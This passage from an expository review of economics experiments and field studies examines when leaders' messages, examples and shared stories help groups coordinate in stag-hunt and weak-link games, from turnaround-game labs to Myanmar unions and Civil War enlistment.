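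Cooper and colleagues then moved each advisor to a new group, whose members could see the advisor's record. The number of investors who followed a recommendation to invest fell with the number of times the advisor had previously given bad advice:

| Earlier bad recommendations | Average number investing (of five) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| One | 3.8 |
| Two or more | 2.9 |

Advisors with bad records might also have given worse advice to their new groups. To rule this out, the researchers used the number of times an advisor's estimate had, by chance, made a poor project look good. Unlucky advisors also had less influence on their new groups, so a leader can lose credibility through an honest mistake.

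In a further version, investors saw the same estimate as the advisor, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the project. They followed it about as often, with an average of 4.00 of the five investing when the advisor recommended it, compared with 4.01 when only the advisor had the estimate. Each investor could judge for herself whether the project was promising, but she still needed a sign of whether the others would invest.

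The advisors could send only one of two fixed messages. They couldn't tell a story, appeal to a common identity or explain themselves, yet they got many groups to invest together. Framing can't account for that result, which fits the view that a leader's word works largely as a public signal, provided that past experience has given people reason to expect others to follow it.

Experience alone may not be enough, though. When a computer recommended investing whenever the estimate was 1 or higher, investors followed its advice 67 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for human advisors. Groups also split between investing and not investing more often with the computer. The investors knew that it followed a fixed rule but not what the rule was. They may have trusted it less because it couldn't become more careful after a mistake, as many human advisors did.

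### Who else has heard the advice

In the turnaround game, every employee saw the manager's message at the same time. *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009) varied how widely advice was known. Groups played a weak-link game in generations, and each player left advice for a successor. The advice was private, almost common knowledge or common knowledge. Players had a reason to advise well because they also earned whatever their successors earned. Brandts and Cooper, summarising an early version of the study, report that advice improved coordination if it was common knowledge and good enough. Announcing bad advice publicly does not make it effective, and may make coordination worse if everyone learns that the previous generation recommends caution.

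Advice does not always have to be common knowledge to improve coordination. In *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), pairs of players played a weak-link game for 13 rounds, with partners changing at random. After a few rounds, some players received outside advice to choose the action that leads to the best equilibrium. The experiment varied what players knew about each other's knowledge of the advice. At the lowest level, both had received it but neither could be sure that the other had. At the next level, each also knew that the other had received it. At the highest level, the advice was common knowledge.

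Advice increased coordination on the best equilibrium at every level of shared knowledge. The middle level sometimes worked better than full common knowledge, contrary to what Devetag and colleagues expected. This fits Schönherr's suspicion that further steps of reasoning about one another don't always help.

The number of players probably explains part of the difference between these results. With the payoffs of the turnaround game and a bonus of 6, an employee with one colleague must be 83 percent sure that the colleague will raise effort too, while an employee with three colleagues must be 94 percent sure of each. A leader's message to a pair can therefore work even if it leaves more doubt about who has heard it.

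## When leaders fail: group size, history and conflicting interests

The managers who rescued failing firms in the turnaround game wrote in their own words, could try again every round, and led firms where everyone gained from higher effort. Leaders without these advantages often fail, and when a group does succeed, its leader may have contributed little to the success.

### Credit for an easy job

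Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001), in *The Illusion of Leadership*, tested whether people can tell a good leader from an easy situation. They had small and large groups play a weak-link game. Based on earlier research, they expected small groups to reach the efficient equilibrium nearly always and large groups hardly ever. After two or three rounds, they picked one participant at random to give a speech urging everyone to choose the efficient action. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) note in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* that the speech worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

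The participants then misjudged the cause. Weber (2015) reports in *The Economics of Effective Leadership* that they rated the leader's ability twice, on a scale from 1 to 9. Right after the speech, the leaders of small and large groups got the same ratings, as expected, since they were picked at random. After the eighth and last round, the leaders of the small groups were rated almost 1.5 points higher.

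With the payoffs Weber uses to explain the game, a player does better on average by working harder if there is more than a 50 percent chance that everyone else will too. Suppose a speech gives each listener a 90 percent chance of being willing to work hard. In a pair, each member can be 90 percent sure of the other. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are willing is only 39 percent, so even willing members have reason to hold back. An equally persuasive leader therefore succeeds with the pair but fails with the group of ten.

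Psychologists call the participants' mistake the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain events by people's character and to underrate their circumstances. It also affected what the participants did. In a second experiment, they could vote to replace the leader at a small cost to themselves, and members of large groups did so more often. (An earlier version of the paper, by Weber, Camerer and colleagues (1996), reports a different second experiment, in which large and small groups both coordinated efficiently but gave a second leader less credit than the first.)

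Researchers studying the "romance of leadership" had already argued that people give leaders too much credit, but nobody knows exactly why a real company does well. In this experiment, the researchers knew why the groups differed because they had created the difference themselves. Weber also cites evidence from outside the laboratory. Justin Wolfers found that American voters reward and punish state governors for the effects of changes in the oil price, which governors don't control. The pay of oil company executives also varies with the oil price.

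The illusion weakens any account in which a leader redescribes a situation and the group then cooperates. The participants had heard the speech and played every round, yet they still credited the leader with an effect of group size. Someone reading about Iacocca and Chrysler has much less information. Followers' opinions of a speech are better evidence if researchers collect them before the results are known, and a comparison with similar groups that heard no speech is better still.

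Effort rose after the speech in both small and large groups, but the increase didn't last in the large ones. The experiment therefore does not show that speeches are useless.

### Followers who do not follow

*Communication, leadership and coordination failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2017) examines how much a leader can achieve with very limited means. In the experiment, 252 students in Nottingham played in groups of four, again choosing up to 40 hours of effort. Their payoffs were those of the employees in the turnaround game at its lowest bonus.

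In 58 groups, one member, picked at random, led for ten rounds. Five other groups never had a leader. Some leaders suggested a number of hours, and then all four members chose at the same time. Others chose first, and the other three saw that choice before making their own. In 30 groups the leader took over after ten rounds without one, and in 28 the leader led the first ten rounds and then stepped down.

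Of the 35 groups that began without a leader, 32 had a lowest effort of zero by the tenth round. Leaders then took over in 27 of these. Average effort immediately rose to about 14 hours, but the lowest effort hardly moved, and by the twentieth round it was zero in all 27 groups.

Leaders who were there from the start did somewhat better. In the tenth round, the lowest effort was above zero in 9 of their 28 groups, compared with 3 of the 35 groups without a leader. But that number fell from 9 to 6 as soon as the leaders stepped down, and to 5 by the end. Leaders who went first did about as well as those who made suggestions.

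Much of the extra effort was wasted because other members didn't match it. Over all 20 rounds, members of groups that had a leader at some point earned an average of 191 points a round, compared with 183 for members of groups that never had one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and both averages are below the 200 points a round that anyone could have earned by never making an effort.

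Each follower had to state in advance what she would do for every number the leader might suggest or choose. Most either matched the leader or chose zero whatever the leader did. In the leader's first round, about 30 percent of followers in groups with a history of low effort would have chosen zero if the leader suggested 40 hours. By the leader's tenth round, about 75 percent would have.

Even a few followers who always choose zero can make following the leader a bad idea. Suppose the leader has committed to 40 hours. A follower who chooses zero is sure of 200 points. If she matches the leader, she gets 240 if the other two followers also match and nothing if either chooses zero. Matching therefore earns her more on average only if the chance that both others match is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If one follower in ten always chooses zero and the rest match, that chance is 81 percent,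 and she averages 194 points by matching. If three in ten always choose zero, she averages only 118.

Dong and colleagues therefore conclude that choosing zero was rational for each member, given how the others behaved. They blame mainly the followers, but also the leaders. In 22 of the 58 groups with leaders, the leader could have raised the lowest effort in the first round of leadership by choosing differently. Many leaders also ignored their own advice. Those who made suggestions from the start proposed an average of 23 hours but worked 15, while their followers worked 17.

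Followers responded more strongly to a leader who went first than to one who only made a suggestion. But leaders who went first chose lower numbers than the other leaders suggested, which helps explain why the two methods had similar results.

A group's history mattered partly because people could see that others had given up. When leaders went first, followers in failed groups were at first about as willing to match them as followers in new groups, but slightly more of them always chose zero. Everyone saw the group's four effort levels after each round, and the more zeros a follower saw, the more likely she was to stop following too. The small initial difference therefore grew large.

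In a weak-link group, a leader who hopes to change how members see their situation may persuade three out of four and still achieve nothing.

### Leading by example

Leaders who choose first take a risk that leaders who only talk do not. Cartwright and colleagues studied leading by going first, using the easier payoffs of the original weak-link game. With these payoffs, a follower needs only a 50 percent chance that the other two will match the leader for following to be worthwhile, instead of 83 percent. At the University of Kent, members of four-person groups each chose a number from 1 to 7. In some groups a random member led each round, and in others the leader was whoever chose first.

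Four-person groups with a leader did better than four-person groups without one, and by the end they did about as well as three-person groups without one. This may be because a follower who has seen the leader's choice is uncertain about only two other people, as in a three-person group. But a good example from the leader did more than remove uncertainty about one person. When the leader chose 7 in the first round, followers chose 5.2 on average, compared with 4.3 in the three-person groups.

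Some leaders helped groups recover from the lowest possible choice. In 37 groups with leaders, the lowest choice was 1 at some point. Twelve of these groups later raised it to 5 or more, in each case after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. No group without a leader recovered this far.

Leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds and 1 in about a quarter. Cartwright and colleagues therefore blame the leaders more than the followers, though they also show why a leader might hesitate to choose 7. Randomly picked leaders who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average, less than the 0.70 they could have guaranteed themselves, while their followers earned 0.81.

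Volunteers did no better overall than leaders picked at random. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that many people who believe in leading by example would still rather wait for someone else to do it. These people sometimes have to lead when the leader is picked at random, but they can wait when leading is voluntary.

Leaders have had more success in other experiments. Dong and colleagues cite one with more favourable payoffs, in which suggestions and examples raised effort by similar amounts. Cartwright and colleagues mention unfinished research on groups of ten, led throughout by the member with the highest test score. Leading by example quickly made these groups efficient, and they stayed efficient if everyone could see the lowest choice of the previous rounds. Leadership can therefore help large groups, although a permanent leader with a good test score may have had more authority than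 one picked at random.

Followers can also learn about the payoffs from a leader's example. Weber describes an experiment by Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund, which he illustrates with a boss and a worker who each decide whether to work at the weekend. The work is equally likely to be highly productive, moderately productive or useless. If it is moderately productive, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 150 if both work and 100 if both relax, but if only one works, that person gets 75 and the other gets 175.

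Workers who knew how productive the weekend would be followed a working boss only a third of the time. Workers who didn't know followed 81 percent of the time. They could infer that the weekend wasn't useless, because the boss would have stayed at home if it were. In the two remaining cases, the worker earns 225 on average by working and 212.5 by relaxing. This resembles the "fog of cooperation" in Gibbons and colleagues' model. But this kind of leadership works only if the boss knows something that the worker doesn't, and the leaders in Kent and Nottingham knew no more about the payoffs than their followers.

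### When only one side gains

In the games so far, everyone gains from reaching the efficient equilibrium. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, tested what happens when only one player does. Players recruited online were paired to play one of two stag hunts. The efficient equilibrium gave the pair the same total payoff in both games, but both players gained from reaching it in one game and only one player gained in the other. Some pairs could not communicate, while in others one or both players could announce which action they intended to take. Participants played 15 rounds with randomly changing partners, and the table shows how often pairs reached the efficient equilibrium in the last 5.

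| | No messages | One player announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players gain | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Only one player gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

When one player could make an announcement, both players nearly always followed it, even in the unequal game (at least 80 percent of the time). But senders proposed the efficient action less often in the unequal game. When both players stood to gain, 92 percent of announcements were for the efficient action. In the unequal game, the share fell to 48 percent when the sender had nothing to gain and 38 percent when the sender was the one who would benefit. The people with most to gain may have doubted that their partners would go along with a plan that paid only one of them. Agranov suggests that players cared about the inequality.

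Each condition had only about 20 participants, and Agranov did not test a game in which one player gains a lot and the other a little, which is probably more common in real organisations. The messages were also fixed, so a player who stood to gain couldn't offer to share the benefit or explain why the plan was fair.

### When followers know more than the leader

Followers may also have information that the leader needs and a reason to hide it. In *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, Brandts and Cooper (2025) give the example of employees who would all save money by using the same software, but who each prefer the package they already know. Their manager can't simply pick the best package, because the employees know more about the software.

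In their experiment, two agents need to choose the same option out of five. The first agent always prefers high numbers and the second prefers low ones. The manager earns the sum of the agents' payoffs. The option that gives the highest sum changes at random each round, and only the agents know which it is. The table shows three of the possible results in a round where option 1 is best overall.

| Both agents use | First agent | Second agent | Total |
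|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Option 3 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Option 5 | 38 | 10 | 48 |

Option 3 is a safe compromise. Always using it gives an average total of 70.4, while always using the best option gives 80. Over many rounds, both agents gain from using the best option, averaging 40 each instead of 35.2. But in the round shown, the first agent would rather the manager didn't find out that option 1 is best.

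Brandts and Cooper compared several ways of making the decision. When the agents chose for themselves and could send only fixed messages or none, they often failed to match and earned less than the safe compromise would have given them. When they could chat freely, they usually matched, though more often on the safe compromise than on the best option. Advice from the manager helped some groups find the best option but led others to mismatch, so on balance it added little.

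A manager who made the choice for both agents could guarantee that they matched. But with fixed messages, the agents often lied about which option was best, and the total was no higher than with the safe compromise. Groups clearly beat the compromise only when the manager decided after a free three-way chat, and they then achieved about half the possible gain. The agents almost never lied in these chats, although theory predicts that they would tell the manager nothing useful.

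Brandts and Cooper can't fully explain this honesty. They tried a richer set of fixed messages that imitated several features of a chat, but it reduced lying by less than half as much as real chat did and did not improve results. Perhaps people find it harder to deceive someone they are talking to, or perhaps a conversation makes the three feel more like a team.

Either way, the managers succeeded by getting honest information and then making the decision themselves, a remedy Foss had suggested for coordination problems that common knowledge does not solve. Advice alone had worked well in the turnaround game, but it was not enough when the agents wanted different things.

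### Why some leaders succeed and others don't

Three experiments put leaders in charge of groups that had already failed to coordinate, with different results. The fourth column shows how confident a member of a leaderless group must be that each of the others will choose high effort before high effort is worth choosing, assuming the others decide independently.

| | Members | What the leader could do | Confidence needed | Result |
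|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwright and colleagues | 4 | Go first | 79% | 12 of 37 groups recovered to at least 5 out of 7 |
| Dong and colleagues | 4 | Go first or suggest a number | 94% | All 27 groups ended at zero |
| Brandts and colleagues, random leader, bonus of 6 | 5 | Write freely | 96% | Lowest effort averaged 20 hours out of 40 |

The first two rows suggest that payoffs matter a lot. Going first rescued about a third of the groups when the risk was moderate and none when it was high.

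Payoffs can't explain the difference between the last two rows. Brandts and colleagues used the same payoff formula as Dong and colleagues, with larger groups, and they too picked leaders at random from groups that had nearly all fallen to zero. Yet their leaders achieved far more. The most obvious difference is that Brandts and colleagues' leaders could write whatever they liked, while the leaders in Nottingham could send only a number. That kept the Nottingham leaders from giving a reason, and the leaders in Florida got more effort when they gave one.

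This comparison is the best sign so far that a leader's words do more than point to an option. It isn't proof, because the Florida groups had failed for only six rounds and the Nottingham groups for ten, and the students in the two places may have differed in other ways. It also doesn't show that framing made the difference, because a leader who writes freely can also plead, thank people and answer their doubts.

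Free-form messages aren't always needed, since a single fixed announcement was enough for most of Agranov's pairs when both players gained. They also don't guarantee success. In the turnaround game, a third of the groups whose managers could write were still failing completely at the end.

Repetition probably helps as well. Weber and colleagues' leaders spoke once, and the effort they inspired in large groups faded, while leaders in the turnaround game could write again before every round. But the leaders in Nottingham also made a new suggestion or choice every round, and this did not help them after their groups had failed.

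The successes provide the least evidence about group size. The groups that leaders rescued with free messages had four or five employees. None of these experiments let the leader of a much larger group write to it freely, round after round.

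## Measured effects of leaders and shared stories outside the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, leaders address strangers for a few rounds, with small sums of money at stake. Union organisers and army officers deal with people who know them, and may ask them to give up a day off or risk their lives. A few researchers have compared groups that had such a leader, or heard a particular speech or story, with similar groups that did not. Researchers do not set the payoffs in these cases, so it is often unclear whether the people involved faced a stag hunt.

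### A speech to people who work alone

Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, tested whether a leader's style of speaking affects workers' effort. The job was to put about 30,000 fundraising letters into envelopes for a children's hospital in Birmingham, England, in November 2013. An agency hired 120 temporary workers, and the results cover 106 of them. The workers came in small groups for instructions, heard an actor speak for five minutes about the campaign and took the letters home. Each earned £28.40.

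The researchers randomly assigned each session to one of three conditions. In the first, workers heard a standard speech. In the second, they heard a charismatic speech that had much the same content and the same number of words, but more than twice as many metaphors, anecdotes, contrasts and similar devices per sentence. In the third, they heard the standard speech and also earned 12p for each envelope above 220.

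| | Envelopes per worker | Cost per envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speech | 231 | 12.3p |
| Charismatic speech | 271 | 10.5p |
| Standard speech and piece rate | 278 | 13.4p |

The charismatic speech raised output by 17 percent, almost as much as the piece rate did, and quality did not fall. If the two speeches were equally effective, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100, or 6 in 100 after allowing for workers in the same session influencing one another.

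This was not a stag hunt, because a worker's pay did not depend on the other workers, and each envelope helped the hospital however many the others filled. The workers were also at home, where they couldn't see each other. The speech most likely raised effort by making them care more about doing the job well, but it doesn't seem to have changed how people saw the job. When the researchers showed the two speeches to about 300 people online, viewers of the charismatic version found the speaker more charismatic but did not rate the work as more meaningful.

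The researchers then tried similar speeches on people whose earnings did depend on one another. Students in Lausanne played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 points per round and received 0.4 points for every point in the pot. They first watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute. The table shows the average contribution in three experiments with 964 participants in total.

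| How participants watched | Plain speech | Charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with contributions also raising money for a children's hospital | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together, with the same donations | 13.6 | 16.1 |

In the first experiment, groups that saw no speech contributed 7.9 points. Charisma made a clear difference only when people watched together. Participants in all three experiments knew that everyone in their group saw the same speech, so they learned little more about who had heard it by watching together, but they could see one another listening.

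Before the first round, participants who had watched the charismatic speech together did not expect significantly more of their group than those who had watched the plain one, and at first they gave only slightly more (16.7 points compared with 15.6). The gap widened later because their contributions fell more slowly. Antonakis and colleagues infer that the speech sustained contributions by creating a shared identity rather than by raising expectations. This is plausible, but the test could have missed a small difference in expectations, which can grow over time among conditional cooperators. The researchers also ran the experiments at different times, and if charisma had the same effect in the second and third experiments, chance alone would make it appear this much larger in the third about 10 times in 100.

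Charismatic devices don't always work. When the researchers added them to written messages in a similar game, contributions did not change. In a field experiment by Kvaløy and colleagues, motivational sentences improved data-entry work only when the workers also had financial incentives.

### The same story in private and in public

A speech to a group may persuade each listener, and it also shows each listener that the others have heard it. To separate these effects, Arias (2018), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, varied whether people heard the same story in private or in public.

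The setting was San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous village of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. UNESCO and a local organisation produced an audio soap opera, 57 minutes long, about a young couple from the village whose loving husband gradually becomes violent. The village has a loudspeaker on top of the town hall, but the slopes are so steep that some households can't hear it clearly. This made four groups possible:

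- Outside the loudspeaker's reach, Arias randomly invited some households to listen to the story privately on a CD.
- The other households there got nothing.
- Within its reach, Arias randomly invited some households to hear the broadcast together at a community meeting.
- The other households there could hear it from home.

Arias then surveyed 340 people in 200 households. The CD had no effect, but people within the loudspeaker's reach were less accepting of violence against women, thought their neighbours were less accepting of it too, and were more supportive of equality between the sexes. They were also more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. The broadcast could have these effects without the meeting.

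The script presented its message as the village's own view, with lines such as "citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong". Someone who hears this alone on a CD cannot tell whether the neighbours have heard it too, let alone whether they agree. *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with women's political activism in Kyrgyzstan. A woman may learn in private that most people support such activism and still hold back because she thinks the others haven't learned it. *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms* (González-Torres, 2022), a study of community radio in Guinea during the Ebola epidemic, suggests that local stations may influence norms especially strongly because their broadcasts become common knowledge in a community.

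Arias treats a social norm as a coordination problem: each person wants to follow it only if others do. This makes sense for speaking up about a violent neighbour, since someone who does so alone may be shunned. It fits the violence itself less well, because a man can hit his wife at home whatever other men do. Arias replies that abusive men do think about who might find out and how those people would react. Still, the study measured survey answers, so the payoffs are a matter of interpretation.

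Arias also could not randomly assign households to one side of the slope, although those on the two sides were similar in the characteristics recorded in a housing survey. The loudspeaker may have influenced listeners in ways other than by creating common knowledge. It had previously carried only occasional sales announcements, so the first soap opera made in the village was an unusual event, and broadcasting it from the town hall may have suggested official approval.

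Even so, this is the best field evidence on how a shared description works. The same story worked when people heard it in public but not when they heard it in private, which is hard to explain if stories work only by persuading people one by one.

### Union leaders in Myanmar

The Mexican study involved no leaders. In *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) studied the unpaid "line leaders" who recruit and advise members of garment workers' unions in Myanmar. In early 2020, the country's largest union confederation was preparing to negotiate a new national minimum wage and invited workers from 17 factories to discuss it on their day off.

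The researchers divided 914 workers into groups of five or six and randomly placed a line leader in some of them, without announcing who the leader was. In groups without a leader, a worker's preferred minimum wage ended up an average of 1,194 kyat from what the union's leaders wanted. Having a leader in the group reduced that distance by 266 kyat, or 22 percent. (The minimum wage at the time was 4,800 kyat a day.) Leaders from another factory, whom few of the workers had met, seem to have had a similar effect. Workers in groups with a leader talked less, but they felt more strongly that their group had reached a consensus.

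The leaders changed which wage the workers wanted, but not which wage they expected the negotiations to produce. Transcripts suggest that the leaders did this by introducing figures and information early in the discussion. At this stage the leaders were persuading workers who did not yet have to risk anything on what the others would do.

After lunch, Boudreau and colleagues tried to create such a risk. They asked workers to stay for an unexpected survey of living costs. The survey would take up the rest of the workers' only day off, but it would help the union in its negotiations. If everyone in a discussion group stayed, the researchers would also give 8,000 kyat to the union's training centre. They varied whether a leader or a researcher invited each worker, and what they told workers about the leader's part in the invitations.

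An invitation from a leader made no difference to attendance, perhaps because leaders and researchers had to use the same script. However, attendance was 12 percentage points higher among workers who learned that a leader would invite all but one of their group than among those who learned that a leader would invite only one. This difference is large, since only about a third of the comparison group attended, but one of this size would arise by chance about 15 times in 100. The pandemic stopped the fieldwork early, so the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was due to chance.

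Boudreau and colleagues interpret the result as coordination, with the leader in effect announcing that everyone was going to take part. The donation did make the choice somewhat like a weak-link game. Suppose an afternoon is worth 3,000 kyat to a worker, about half a day's pay, and she values a kyat for the training centre half as much as one of her own. If the donation is her only reason to stay, she should stay only if she is at least 75 percent sure that everyone else will. If there are four others who decide independently, each must be about 93 percent likely to stay for her to be that sure. The chance that all four stay is about 1 percent if each is one-third likely to stay, and still only 4 percent if each is 45 percent likely.

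Most of those who stayed therefore probably had another reason, such as wanting to help with the survey. Their choice was not a stag hunt, and the number of invitations may have mattered because it showed how much the union wanted people to come.

### Exiled revolutionaries and army volunteers

The largest estimated effect of leaders comes from the American Civil War (1861–1865). After revolutions failed in the German states in 1848 and 1849, the authorities exiled many of their leaders to the United States. Most of these "Forty-Eighters" returned to politics in the mid-1850s, when the conflict over slavery intensified. Dippel and Heblich (2018), in *Leadership and Social Movements*, traced almost 500 of them and compared the towns where they settled with similar towns where none did.

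The study matched 54 Forty-Eighter towns with 207 others in the same states, of similar size and with similar numbers of German immigrants. Having at least one Forty-Eighter raised a town's enlistment in the Union Army by about two-thirds. In a typical town, that meant 20 volunteers for every 100 men instead of 12.

The exiles might have chosen towns that were already hostile to slavery. To address this, Dippel and Heblich looked at the ships the exiles took. Most exiles had left Europe in a hurry with no destination in mind, and which ship they took was largely a matter of chance. During a voyage of up to ten weeks, they got to know other passengers, many of whom did have a destination. Of the 152 exiles the researchers found on passenger lists, 46 percent settled in a town that somebody on the same ship had named as a destination. When the researchers compared towns named on these ships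 with towns that were equally popular among German immigrants in general, they estimated a similar effect on enlistment. Other Germans who arrived in the same years had no separate effect.

The exiles offered a new frame. Earlier abolitionists had mostly argued from religion and morality, but Friedrich Kapp, a Forty-Eighter who wrote for a New York newspaper, called slavery part of an "eternal conflict between a small privileged class" and everybody else. In those terms, a northern labourer might see a dispute about the South as his own.

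But the exiles also founded newspapers and joined the Turner societies, gymnastics clubs that had become political organisations and whose members often enlisted together. Dippel and Heblich estimate that the presence of a German-language newspaper or a Turner society accounts for about a quarter of the exiles' effect. A club can spread an argument and also let members learn who else is willing to enlist.

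Dippel and Heblich also searched old newspapers and found 27 reports of Forty-Eighters giving speeches or organising events in support of the war. After these events, enlistment in the town rose by about 60 percent for two weeks and then returned to normal. It rose by about 50 percent for two weeks after a Forty-Eighter enlisted. The researchers treat these figures as suggestive, since a speaker may have come because a town was already enthusiastic.

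Enlisting in the Union Army had some features of a stag hunt. Men from the same town usually joined up together so that they could serve in the same unit, and a man who would go only if his friends did needed to know what they would do. He could find out at a public meeting. The choice was also a social dilemma, because his own enlistment would hardly affect the result of the war and he would benefit from a northern victory even if he stayed at home. Pay can't explain why so many went, since a private earned about $13 a month, less than a farmhand.

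Desertion is closer to a stag hunt, because holding a position is safer if the others hold it too. In companies with a Forty-Eighter as captain, soldiers were between 23 and 31 percent less likely to desert, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. In companies where one served in the lower ranks, they were between 8 and 17 percent less likely. A captain can punish deserters, so his soldiers may have stayed out of fear. Fear of punishment explains less of the effect of Forty-Eighters in the ranks, who had little power over anyone. However, only 22 Forty-Eighters were captains, and men who chose to serve with a well-known revolutionary may have been unusually committed.

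### Storytellers in hunter-gatherer camps

Leaders can also pass on norms through stories that a whole community knows. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, studied the Agta, who live mainly by fishing and gathering in the northern Philippines. Elders told the researchers four stories, each of which could plausibly change how listeners see their own situation. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who will light the sky, prove equally strong and agree to take turns. In another, a winged ant looks for friends among the birds and wasps, but they all reject her, and she returns to the other ants, who make her their queen. In a third, animals who want to camp by a river take turns keeping watch and together trick a giant who would have eaten any of them alone.

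The researchers asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers among them. They also had 290 people play a game in private. Each player received up to ten portions of rice, each about enough for a meal, and could keep each portion or give it to a particular camp-mate. On average, players kept 63 percent of their portions.

People gave away more rice in camps with more good storytellers. Smith and colleagues scored each camp by the percentage of its members who named each person as a good storyteller, averaged across the camp. Scores ranged from 3 to 21 percent, and each additional point was associated with a 2.2-point increase in the percentage of rice given away. At that rate, players in the highest-scoring camp would give away 39 percentage points more than those in the lowest-scoring one, but the data are compatible with anything from 9 to 69 points.

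The rice game doesn't quite fit the theory of Smith and colleagues, who argue that stories help people cooperate when they want to but don't know whether others will. A player always ends up with more rice by keeping it, whatever the others do, and giving it away does not increase the total. The game measures generosity, so the results may mean that stories change what people want, or that they teach what a decent person does.

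The stories may also have nothing to do with the results, because the camps differ in other ways. The researchers controlled for camp size and kinship, but friendly camps may tell more stories. The researchers call their findings largely correlational and suggest following camps over time as storytellers join or leave.

The Agta value their storytellers. When asked whom they would like to live with, they were about twice as likely to name a skilled storyteller as an unskilled one, and skill at storytelling mattered more to their choices than skill at fishing. Storytellers also received more rice in the game. Cooperative people might therefore seek out storytellers, so groups with good storytellers could be more cooperative even if the stories had no effect.

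### Real leaders and unknown payoffs

Laboratory experiments may understate what leaders can do, because experimenters often pick leaders at random, while real leaders differ from the people they lead. The union leaders in Myanmar were more extroverted, conscientious and persistent than the other workers, and gave more to an orphanage when researchers handed them money to keep or donate. They also led without pay, and many said that leading had harmed them at work. Followers may trust someone who has made such sacrifices more than a student whom a computer picked to lead.

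The historical evidence also covers much longer periods than any experiment. The effect of a Forty-Eighter's speech faded within two weeks, but the Forty-Eighters' companies had fewer desertions throughout the war. Their towns were also more likely to form a branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation founded in 1909. This later effect may reflect the clubs and newspapers that carried the Forty-Eighters' arguments as well as the arguments themselves, since both can become part of local culture over half a century.

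None of these studies can observe the payoffs as people saw them. A leader may make people ashamed to stay behind, which lowers the break-even probability just as pride in taking part does. Some people would then join in without becoming more confident in the others, and a researcher who only counted those who joined could not tell this leader from one who had raised everyone's confidence.

Boudreau and colleagues tested for such pressure by telling some workers that a leader would see whether they stayed. Attendance rose by 4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in an experiment of that size. A sharper test would have a real leader give the same message to some people in private and to others in public, as Arias did with a soap opera.

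## Other ways to reach the efficient equilibrium, compared with framing

A group can reach the efficient equilibrium without anyone changing how its members see the situation. Someone can increase the reward for cooperation or grow the group slowly. The members can also choose whom to work with, watch one another, or talk. Framing is the main route only if it achieves more than these other methods, or if they fail without it.

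### Safer payoffs

Dal Bó and colleagues had people play sixteen stag hunts at once, and the results show how far payoffs alone can move players toward the efficient equilibrium. In the main version, 70 students at Brown University played for 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. The screen called the options "1" and "2". Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters 60 each. The games differed only in what the players got when one hunted stag and the other hare. The table shows five of the games.

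| Break-even probability | Lone stag hunter gets | Hare hunter gets if the other hunts stag | Hunted stag, round 1 | Hunted stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40 | 25 | 84% | 97% |
| 40% | 30 | 45 | 74% | 80% |
| 55% | 30 | 65 | 56% | 36% |
| 80% | 40 | 85 | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 10 | 85 | 40% | 9% |

These students were told nothing about partnership or trust, yet by the last round nearly all of them hunted stag in the safest game and hardly any did in the riskiest. Much of that gap developed as they gained experience. In another version, the researchers rewarded participants with chances of winning a prize, to try to cancel out any dislike of gambling. This method made no difference by the last round, so the students who avoided the stag were probably wary of each other rather than of risk in general.

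One row does not fit the pattern. More players chose stag in the game with a break-even probability of 80 percent, the same as in Montpellier, than in the game at 55 percent. In the 80 percent game, a pair gains 30 points each by moving from hare to stag, while a lone stag hunter loses only 20. In Montpellier the gain was 2 and the loss 3. Silva's idea that a large gap between the two equilibria draws attention to the better one would explain this.

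Payoffs also left much of the students' behavior unexplained. In a game with a break-even probability of 43 percent, more than 90 percent of the students in one session ended up hunting stag, while fewer than 20 percent did in another session with identical instructions. Behavior also depended on whether students faced one game or several. When students played only one of the sixteen games, with a break-even probability of 62 percent, the share hunting stag rose to a high level with experience. Among students who faced that game alongside the fifteen others, the share fell from 47 to 20 percent. Dal Bó and colleagues suspected that sixteen games were harder to think about, but making a single game more complex, with five options instead of two, gave much the same results. Nobody yet knows exactly why facing a game alongside others changes how people play it.

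Payoffs may work largely by changing what people expect of one another. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) had people choose in many coordination games without learning any results, and asked what they thought others would do. Their choices depended on both how attractive the efficient outcome was and how safe the alternative was. Differences in their beliefs about others accounted for their response to safety and for most of their response to the attraction of the efficient outcome. A label and a better payoff may therefore both work, in the end, by making players more confident in one another.

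Members can also raise the payoff from working together. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, had more than 600 people play a stag hunt in pairs. In every round, each partner first decided whether to pay for an investment that would make working together more valuable for the rest of their pairing. Each then chose between a team task, which paid well only if both chose it, and an individual task with a safe payoff. For example, if the individual task pays 8 and the team task pays 10 when both choose it but 5 to someone who chooses it alone, the break-even probability that the partner chooses the team task is 60 percent. If the partners' investments raise the 10 to 13, that probability falls to 37.5 percent.

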